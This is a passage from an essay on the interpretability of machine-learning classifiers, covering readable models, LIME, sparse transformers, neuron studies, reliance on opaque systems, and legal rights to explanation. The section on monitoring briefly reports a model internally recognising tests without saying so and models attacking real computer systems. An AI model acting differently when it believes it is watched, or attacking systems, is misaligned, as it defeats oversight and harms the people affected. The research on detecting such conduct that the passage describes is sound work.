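| What is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse it? | easy | easy | hard |
| Do these features guarantee it, whatever the others are? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | hard | easy | very hard |
| With these features fixed, how many combinations of the others give the same verdict? | easy | hard | hard |

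A question is "easy" if some program can answer it in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the classifier, and "hard" if most computer scientists believe no such program exists. The very hard question would probably stay hard even for a program that could instantly check any proposed set of features.

For a linear classifier, we can find the fewest feature changes that flip the verdict by changing features one at a time, starting with the one that could move the total most. This doesn't work for a network, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. Checking whether a given set of features guarantees a network's verdict is the same kind of problem as verification, and is hard for the same reason.

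These results support the common view that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear classifiers. They also show that neither trees nor linear classifiers are more interpretable for every question. A linear classifier is better for a loan applicant who wants the shortest sufficient reason for a rejection, while a tree is better for an official who wants to know how many kinds of applicant would also be rejected.

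In 2024, Federico Adolfi and colleagues obtained similar results for circuits inside networks. Many versions of the search for a circuit are hard, including finding the smallest one that suffices, and many stay hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Some less ambitious searches are easy. All these results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier to analyze than the hardest network of the same size.

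### Models built to be read

For decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment, we could avoid the problem by using only models that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this and gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest.
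2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A learning algorithm called CORELS found this list, which Rudin reports is as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, and can object to that. A judge can also see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

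CORELS also proves that no list of the permitted kind scores better than the one it returns. A list's score is the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a small penalty for each rule, so lower is better. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the best list so far scores 0.35. If two opening rules already misclassify 34% of all training cases, any list that starts with them will score at least 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36, because later rules can't change the verdicts on cases the opening rules have classified. The program can discard all of these lists without examining them. The proof is complete when the program has examined or discarded every possible list. Researchers have extended this approach to decision trees with few branches.

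A short rule list also has a good generalization bound. Suppose a list has three rules and a final line for everyone else. Each rule uses one of 100 conditions, fixed before seeing the data, and makes one of two predictions. The final line also makes one of those two predictions, so 200 × 200 × 200 × 2 = 16 million lists are possible. With 5,000 training cases and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the finite-class bound adds √((16.6 + 3.0)/10,000), or about 4.4 percentage points, to the training error.

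Such a list has guarantees and functional transparency, but the guarantees don't make it transparent. Suppose we replace its conditions with 100 others, such as "hidden unit 12 is above 0.3", taken from a network trained on different data. CORELS can still prove that its list is the best one, and the bound still adds 4.4 points, but nobody can say what the rules mean. The original list is readable because it is short and its conditions are about things like age and prior offenses, while the proofs depend only on its being short.

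### What readable models cost

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When the features are meaningful, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Because the researchers could read their models, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm would have. In her work on medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, Rudin had not found an important decision that required a black box.

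The pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built from readable curves is further evidence, since it was slightly more accurate than a random forest. There is also reason to expect such results, because a Rashomon set with a great many equally accurate classifiers is more likely to contain a readable one.

But much of this evidence comes from problems where no model does very well. The best linear classifier for the COMPAS data was wrong about a third of the people, and a more complex model can't do much better if the remaining outcomes are mostly unpredictable from the records. Breiman's comparison of single trees with random forests fits this pattern. The forests were much more accurate at recognizing printed letters but hardly more accurate at predicting diabetes. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, and hopes to build some interpretability into the networks.

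In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models designed to be easier to read. They estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability.

### How LIME explains a verdict

If a hospital already uses a complex classifier and won't replace it, another option is to produce post-hoc explanations. LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a well-known method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. It works like this:

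1. Make altered versions of the input, for example by deleting words from an email.
2. Run the classifier on each version and record the output.
3. Give each version an importance, which is higher the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs by minimizing the sum of importance × (classifier's output − linear model's output)².
5. Limit the linear model to a few features, and report their weights as the explanation.

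We can do this by hand for the office invitation that the three-word filter blocked. We write 1 for "blocked" and 0 for "let through", and halve the importance for each deleted word.

| Words left in the email | Filter's output | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| prize, click, meeting | 1 | 1 |
| prize, click | 1 | 1/2 |
| prize, meeting | 0 | 1/2 |
| click, meeting | 0 | 1/2 |
| prize | 1 | 1/4 |
| click | 1 | 1/4 |
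| meeting | 0 | 1/4 |
| none | 0 | 1/8 |

The best linear fit starts at 0.15, adds 0.56 for "prize" and 0.56 for "click", and subtracts 0.44 for "meeting". It is above 0.5 for exactly the four versions that the filter blocks. If the explanation may contain only two words, "meeting" is left out. The fit then gets two of the eight versions wrong, and the sender doesn't learn that "meeting" counted in the email's favor.

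An email with a hundred different words has too many versions to try, so LIME tries a random sample of them. In the medical example that Creel discusses, LIME gives the doctor a short list of the main reasons for a diagnosis of flu: sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue.

### Does LIME provide functional transparency?

Creel says that LIME provides functional transparency, at least for the decision being explained. She also grants that the original system never builds LIME's linear model, and later describes LIME as wrapping "an ersatz explanation around the true functioning of the program". These claims seem to conflict, since functional transparency was supposed to mean knowing which algorithm the program carries out.

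LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so it would give the same explanation for both of the "exactly one" networks, and we can't use it to find out which procedure a classifier uses. Creel overstates what LIME does when she writes that it provides "the parts of the algorithm used to make the particular decision".

Creel can keep both claims if the rules in her definition may be regularities in the learned function, whatever steps produce them. LIME then provides a little functional transparency, as does a proof that a credit score never falls when income rises. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes functional interpretation, which concerns how the whole function connects inputs to outputs, from mechanistic interpretation, which concerns the operations inside. LIME's interpretation is functional in this sense, but it covers only the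 neighborhood of one input. Creel's argument about deep networks, however, concerns how the learned "algorithm" produces a classification, and LIME is not enough to tell us that. She treats knowing the rules and knowing the algorithm as the same thing, but LIME gives us some knowledge of the rules without knowledge of the algorithm.

Even when a LIME explanation describes the learned function correctly in one case, it may not apply in others. When both inputs of an "exactly one" network are on, the scheme above gives the first input a weight of −0.33. When only the first is on, its weight is +1. Both explanations are right where they apply, but a person who saw only one would misunderstand the network.

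Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations more generally. An explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when. It may also rely on different features than the model does. The journalists who investigated COMPAS fitted a linear model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so the linear model could have given race a weight even if COMPAS never used it.

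This second problem affects LIME less. The journalists used the records of real people, among whom race and criminal history vary together. LIME changes the features itself, so it can change one while keeping the others fixed, and a feature that the classifier doesn't use gets a weight of about zero. However, many of the altered inputs are unrealistic, such as emails with a random third of the words missing, and a classifier may respond to them in ways that don't matter for real emails.

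Rudin also argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. If an organization can replace its classifier, this is a good reason to use the explanation instead. But faithful explanations are possible, as the short formula for modular addition shows.

Explanations of image classifiers are often saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affected the output. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look nearly the same, so they can't explain why the network gave one label rather than the other. Creel describes a more informative method, in which Google researchers started with random noise and repeatedly changed it to raise a network's score for "dumbbell". The resulting images contained dumbbells with forearms attached, which suggests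 that the network had learned to use arms as a cue. The researchers still couldn't say which hidden units to change, and they would usually retrain such a network with different photographs.

### Networks with few connections

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out which steps it carries out. Most recent work of this kind is on language models, which are classifiers whose input is a text and whose categories are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

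Gao and colleagues made their models easier to examine by removing most of the connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, eventually leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do it alone. They switched off the rest of the network by freezing each part at its average activity. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

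The circuit for quotation marks has twelve parts and nine connections, and we can follow all of it. An early layer contains one hidden unit that is active for any opening quotation mark and another whose sign shows whether the mark is single or double. Later, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching mark. For this task, at least, we know the learned procedure in the sense Creel asks for.

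Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. In a text of twenty tokens they average 0.1, so the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also caused errors by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Long lists caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability too.

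However, each of the three circuits the researchers explained in words took about a day of work, and they chose those circuits because they looked simple. The parts of the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components the explanation leaves out have another 1,217. For most tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several units that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial share of the remaining weights in such models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

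Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never match the best ordinary ones, because sparse models need extra computing power. As a first step towards explaining ordinary models, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that convert its internal activity into that of an existing model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for single or double quotation marks and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

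### Neurons in ordinary language models

Researchers long thought that the neurons, or hidden units, of ordinary networks were too confusing to study one at a time. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. In 2023, an OpenAI project found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

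In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this picture was largely wrong. He improved the image classifier's design, retrained it at the same size on the same data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he looked separately at the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity. He estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many jobs that seem unrelated are connected by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence.

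Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much of a neuron's weak activity one includes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support part of it. They found that neurons made two unrelated contributions to a model's output at the same time in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model seems to have two unrelated jobs if we look only at the texts that activate it, since some concern the password-cracking program John the Ripper and others the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both.

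To understand how a model reaches its outputs, we would need to know what each neuron does, how the neurons work together, and how many of them matter for a given output. Knowing only what each neuron does would be like having the list of 1,899 words in Burrell's filter without their weights.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how many neurons matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its components for each token. Keeping the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in use in each layer and setting the others to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. An independent follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises about twentyfold,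 so larger models still leave more to explain. Even 320 neurons per layer would add up to 12,800 per token in a model with forty layers, and Søgaard's point about size applies to these as well.

A small rise in the loss can also hide a larger drop in ability. If the loss is inversely proportional to the twentieth root of the computing power used in training, a 2.9% rise makes a model only as good as one trained with about 56% of that computing power. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) raised this issue about sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool at the time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns. Bushnaq estimated that replacing one layer's activity with the rewritten version usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing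 power. If so, the readable patterns left out much of what made the model perform well.

Researchers can also find patterns that mean nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against serious alternatives. The predictions about brackets are better evidence than a plausible label for a neuron, because they could easily have failed when tested on the model.

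### From complete explanations to monitoring

Two of the leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it would concentrate on specific safety problems and measure progress on them. The team was disappointed with the results of more ambitious work, and most existing methods worked poorly on large models and long chains of reasoning.

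Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey also stresses that other tasks have become urgent. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss problems. Investigators also need to know what led a model to misbehave, for example when it attacked real computer systems. Changing priorities for these reasons is not evidence that complete explanations are impossible, and Cammarata's more hopeful essay appeared less than two months earlier.

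Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences and another to reconstruct the activity from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Other methods supported this finding.

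Such a description can show what information a network has at some point, which LIME cannot. But it doesn't show what the network does with that information, and nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true, since they only need to work between the two copies. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

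## When a guarantee can stand in for an explanation

Hospitals, banks and laboratories use many classifiers whose learned procedures nobody has worked out, and they often have little besides evidence that the classifiers perform well. Whether that evidence is enough depends on the use. A doctor may want to act on a diagnosis, an engineer to find faults in a system, and a scientist to explain a disease, while a bank may have to tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

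### Relying on a prediction

In his 2004 book, Humphreys wrote that where nobody can remove the opacity, computational scientists must "abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency". He thought they should instead improve their models by trial and error and treat whatever happens between a model and its results as a black box. Creel quotes the line about transparency in order to reject it.

In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed computational reliabilism, a theory of why people can be justified in believing the results of computer simulations. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, which doesn't follow if an unreliable machine made today's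 cup by luck. The drinker doesn't have to know how the machine works. In the same way, a scientist can be justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation even though nobody could check all its steps.

Someone still has to find out whether the simulation is reliable. *Grounds for trust* lists four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation, which check whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements.
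- Robustness analysis, which checks whether different models of the same thing agree, and why.
- The past successes and failures of the methods used.
- Expert knowledge, which is weak evidence by itself because experts can have idiosyncratic views.

Goldman's theory doesn't require people to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting each check, because a simulation with a faulty random-number generator, for example, may give worthless results. Those reasons depend on further methods, which need reasons of their own, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends.

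Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types. The first is technical performance, such as a low error rate on suitable data. The second is whether the system's categories and assumptions fit what scientists know about the subject. The third is whether its results survive replication and debate among researchers. A generalization bound belongs to the first type. Durán, though a leading defender of relying on opaque systems, considers technical performance necessary but not sufficient.

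Durán's main example is a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on about 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. The network had an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean it was right about 95% of the time, but AUC measures how well a classifier ranks people, not how often its verdicts are right. When the researchers retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. The original network had therefore found a real pattern in the photographs.

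But the pattern may have nothing to do with crime. If the two groups' photographs came from different kinds of sources, for instance, the network could have learned to recognize the source. Durán adds that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which played no part in the network's classifications. A held-out bound for this network could still be correct, since it would only guarantee similar results on more photographs from the same sources.

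Durán also requires a reliable system to give mostly true results over an appropriate range of cases, and warns that this range may be narrow. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. The mismatch shows that a hospital couldn't rely on the American results alone. Watson wasn't necessarily wrong, since doctors in different countries may treat the same cancer differently.

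### The comparison with medicine

Medicine offers the best precedent for relying on something without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades although they still aren't sure how it works. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this would keep the cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped the trial early because more of these people got cancer and died than in the comparison group.

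If knowledge of causes is often so unreliable, a hospital that chooses a readable classifier over a more accurate opaque one may miss diseases in exchange for explanations of little value. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* discusses the charge that this preference is a "lethal prejudice", and replies that doctors may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. A system can't help patients if doctors don't use it. Creel also mentions evidence that doctors distrust and fail to use diagnostic aids that give no reasons, even those shown to reduce errors.

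This reply concerns how doctors behave, and they might learn to trust opaque systems. A more serious problem with the comparison is that a drug trial and a held-out test measure different things. In a trial, researchers give some patients the drug and see whether they do better than the others. In a held-out test, researchers only check whether the classifier's predictions match existing records. The pneumonia networks would have passed such a test despite what they had probably learned about asthma.

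The equivalent of a drug trial would treat some patients with the classifier's help and others without it, then compare their health. Such a trial could have revealed the asthma problem, although some patients might have come to harm first. If the trial succeeded, it would justify relying on the classifier for the same purpose and similar patients, even if nobody knew how it worked. This is the best case for accepting a guarantee without an explanation, but it rests on evidence about the effects of using a classifier, which a bound on its error rate doesn't provide.

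Defenders of opaque classifiers also point out that human experts are opaque. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) remarks that we don't understand how people make decisions either, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) suggests that demanding full transparency from machines may hold them to an unrealistic standard. A doctor who adjusts a treatment because a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials may be unable to say exactly what the judgment is based on. When doctors do give reasons, they may have made them up afterwards.

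So opacity alone can't be a good reason to reject a classifier if we accept the same opacity in doctors. But we can reasonably ask for more evidence about the classifier than about any single doctor. A hospital's doctors trained in different places and can notice one another's mistakes, whereas a thousand hospitals that use copies of one classifier will all make the same mistake about the same kind of patient.

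### Finding errors

A main reason Creel wants transparency is that it helps people find artifacts, by which she means results or behavior that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted. Often, scientists can check a computed result only by looking at how the program produced it.

Her leading example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. By the figures she gives, its detectors registered 600 million collisions per second, and filters discarded all but 100. Physicists at one of the experiments were considering deep networks for this task. The networks are faster than the older methods but don't show why they kept one collision and discarded another, which some physicists called "a nightmare".

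An ordinary error rate is almost useless here. If exactly 100 collisions per second are worth keeping, a filter that discards everything is wrong about only one collision in six million. Physicists can instead simulate interesting collisions and measure what share of them the filter keeps. But they can simulate only particles that some theory describes, and they also hope to find particles that nobody has predicted.

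Another option is to save a random sample of the discarded collisions. Suppose the filter wrongly discards a type of collision that happens once per second, and the physicists save ten random discarded collisions per second. On average, they will wait nearly two years for the sample to include one example, and then they still have to notice it among hundreds of millions of others. If they knew the filter's rule, they might see right away that it discards, for example, every collision in which a particle appears far from the centre.

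But knowing the rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will spot the error. People wrote the software for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Durán attributes the accidents to insufficient testing, cryptic error messages and a lack of backup safety mechanisms. Better testing could have caught the Therac-25's bugs, but it would probably miss the collider filter's error, because the relevant collisions are so rare and nobody knows what to look for.

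### Understanding a system through its goals

Kroll argues that we can understand any system, at least in part, through its design and goals and through its inputs, outputs and effects. Its developers chose what it was for, which data to use and how to test it, and then decided it was good enough to release. If they had no good grounds for that decision, Kroll calls it malpractice and does not accept the system's complexity as an excuse. Aircraft are complex too, but their engineers start with properties that must always hold, such as that a control surface moves when the pilot operates it, and add backup parts so that no single failure can prevent this.

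This is a good argument about responsibility. But a system's goal is what people wanted it to do, and a learned procedure may do something else. The goal of the pneumonia project was to identify patients at high risk, and nobody could have worked out from this goal that the networks would predict lower risk for patients with asthma.

Kroll's example has the same difficulty. A model for judging loan applicants may learn that well-dressed people repay more often. He wants reviewers to reject such a model, because wearing nice clothes doesn't make anyone creditworthy. But they first have to find out that it relies on clothes. If clothing is one of the listed features, they can change it and see whether the score changes. If the model receives a photograph, someone has to either suspect that clothing affects the score and test for it, or discover this by examining the network. Testing works well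 for the errors people think of, so its reliability depends on how many they miss.

Ratti (2026) defends a similar view about scientists in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Humphreys worried in his later work that networks represent the world in ways people can't translate into their own concepts, and that this pushes scientists out of the centre of science. Ratti replies that scientists still decide which problem to solve, which data are representative and how to measure success. In cancer screening, for example, they decide how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to raise a false alarm. The network's internal representations are only one part of the system, and people shape most of the rest.

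Ratti argues that scientists need epistemic control, which they have to the extent that they can establish whether a system meets their field's standards and can follow how it works in the field's own terms. He concedes that shortcuts threaten this control, because people often can't describe the features a network uses and so can't anticipate the resulting errors. His argument shows that scientists control a good deal, but the errors that worry Creel mostly arise in the part they don't control.

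### Explaining a phenomenon

Creel's other main reason for wanting transparency is scientific explanation. On several leading accounts, explaining how something happens means identifying its parts and showing how they cause the result. Creel argues that observing the inputs and outputs of a black box can't provide such an explanation, and quotes physicists who doubted that a deep classifier of collisions would give them much insight into new physics.

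The argument moves quickly from the parts of the phenomenon to the parts of the program. If biologists want to explain a disease, the relevant parts are genes and cells, not hidden units. Emily Sullivan builds on this distinction in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, arguing that we can use a model we don't understand to understand a phenomenon, as long as good evidence connects the two. She calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

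She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of coins on a checkerboard stand for two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough moves, the board is segregated, even though no coin moves just because it is in the minority. The model shows how mild preferences could produce segregation, but not whether they did so in real cities. To find out, researchers needed evidence about why people move, which no one collected for many years. Knowing more about how the model was programmed would not have helped.

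Sullivan then compares three deep networks:

| Network | Evidence that connects it to the phenomenon |
|---|---|
| Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records | Partial. It seems to rely in part on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. |
| A network that recognizes skin cancer in photographs | Extensive. Doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole is related to cancer. |
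| A network that infers sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites | Poor. It uses grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. |

With five photographs per person, the third network had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both faces and sexual orientation. Sullivan objects that grooming has no connection with those hormones. She regards the three networks as equally opaque, so opacity can't be why doctors can learn more from the second than anyone can from the third.

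Sullivan's comparison supports only half of her thesis. Her three examples show that outside evidence matters, but they can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because she treats opacity as the same in all three. In the same way, if three plants get equally little water but different amounts of light, and the one with the most light grows best, we learn that light matters, but not whether water does.

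Her examples of harmless opacity also differ from neural networks in that the function being computed is known. In one example, a climate model has to calculate factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Climate scientists don't need to know which of several methods the program uses, because they know exactly what it computes. Nobody knows an image classifier's learned function that well. Even black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels allow about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, while the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, which uses pictures of this size, has only 70,000 labelled examples.

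Researchers need to know which pattern a network relies on before they can look for evidence that this pattern exists in the world for the right reasons. Schelling's critics knew what to investigate because the preference for similar neighbours is written into the rules of his model. Sullivan can argue that the link is weak for the sexual orientation network only because researchers found out that the network uses grooming. Its AUC alone would not have supported that objection.

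Sullivan accepts a version of this point. Her thesis applies only to networks that are not black boxes "at the highest level", and she thinks researchers meet this condition if they know how a network was trained and tested and roughly what it responds to, for example from saliency maps. Creel and Sullivan therefore agree that scientists need some knowledge of what the network does, but disagree about how much. Saliency maps are weak evidence of this, because they can look nearly the same for a husky and a flute. Sullivan later argues, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that scientists need to know more about a model's inner workings when the risks from error are greater. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2026) continues the debate about her original thesis and proposes a comparison with phenomenological models, which describe regularities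 without explaining what causes them.

According to Ratti, cancer biologists can use a large, opaque network to sort tumours into molecular types, and check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements, but they can't turn it into a mechanistic explanation of a cancer. To do that, they would have to match the network's features, and the relations between them, with parts and processes in the cell. Ratti adds that using such networks can gradually change what scientists aim for. If networks predict well but reveal little about mechanisms, biologists who rely on them may begin to value prediction more.

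If a network predicts schizophrenia from medical records much better than chance, and the bound on its error confirms this, then the records contain information about who will develop schizophrenia. This discovery is the one thing a performance guarantee can contribute to an explanation. It gives researchers a reason to look for the source of the information, but the guarantee doesn't show where to look.

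### Justifying a decision to the person it affects

Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that its classifier is wrong about at most 6.2% of applicants. The applicant still doesn't know whether it was wrong about them, which facts counted against them, or what they could do about it. The bank has defended its choice of classifier but hasn't explained why this applicant was rejected.

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, De Laat (2017) concludes that only oversight bodies should get full access to systems like the bank's classifier, and that developers should prefer models people can understand, even if these are less accurate. De Laat first considered having companies and governments disclose everything, but rejected this for three reasons. Publishing the data could violate people's privacy, dishonest applicants could use the details to cheat, and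 most people couldn't interpret the model, so they would learn little from it.

Kroll also rejects an individual right to explanation, but for different reasons. He argues that an account of one decision doesn't show whether a system treats women or minorities unfairly as a group, and doesn't change the imbalance of power between the applicant and the bank. He would rather make organizations document their assumptions and show that their systems work. But group statistics and individual reasons serve different purposes, and a bank can provide both.

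Walmsley tentatively proposes contestability as a substitute where functional transparency is out of reach. People can challenge a verdict as wrong or unfair without knowing how a system arrived at it. A human could review challenged verdicts, developers could ask users what they consider fair, and the system could learn from successful challenges. In some American cases, courts used COMPAS scores but did not let defendants question the system as they could have questioned a human witness. Walmsley considers this as troubling as the system's opacity.

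Contestability would help people who can show that the result is wrong. If a bank's records list a debt the applicant has repaid, a reviewer can correct the mistake, but the applicant has to know that the bank used this debt. Walmsley himself points out that discrimination against one person is hard to prove, because someone can usually find a plausible defence of a single decision, whereas statistics can reveal discrimination against a group.

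Learning from challenges has a further weakness in lending. Walmsley suggests that a system could learn from borrowers who repaid a loan despite a prediction that they wouldn't. But the bank only finds this out if it lends to them anyway. Most people it rejects never get the chance to prove the prediction wrong, so the system will learn mainly from its mistakes about people it approved.

### What the law requires

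European law has moved towards requiring reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. It mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to their data.

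The Court also decided that a firm does not meet this duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This fits Creel's view that a person can have a complete trace and still lack understanding. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

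Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a further right to an explanation. It applies when a decision relies on certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness, and significantly affects a person. That person can ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule, this right also applies when a human makes the final decision. Under the Act as passed, it starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for such systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would leave Article 86 itself unchanged but delay the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk.

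In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, entitle rejected credit applicants to the specific main reasons they were turned down. Lenders can't just say that an applicant's score was too low. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in guidance that a lender can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on that guidance.

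An example shows how the American and European requirements differ. Suppose a bank adds up points for three factors and approves everyone with at least 60. One method that the official commentary on Regulation B accepts is to compare an applicant's points with the average for people who just passed:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 25 | 26 | 1 |
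| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Time at current address | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 61 | 11 |

The applicant is furthest below the average for time at the current address, so the bank can give "length of residence" as the main reason. The commentary does not require the bank to say how or why this counted against the applicant. The reason is accurate, but even with the average 13 points for residence, the applicant would have 58 points and still be rejected. The kind of explanation the EU Court suggested would show the applicant what would have changed the result, for example an income worth 30 points.

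With a neural network, the bank can't read off such points, so to name the main reasons it needs a post-hoc explanation, which may be wrong. Checking whether a particular change would have reversed the verdict is much easier, since the bank only has to change the applicant's data and rerun the network. So a bank may be able to meet the European standard without knowing the learned procedure at all. It does need to know the part of the learned function near this applicant's data, which a bound on the average error doesn't provide.

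### Where the sides part

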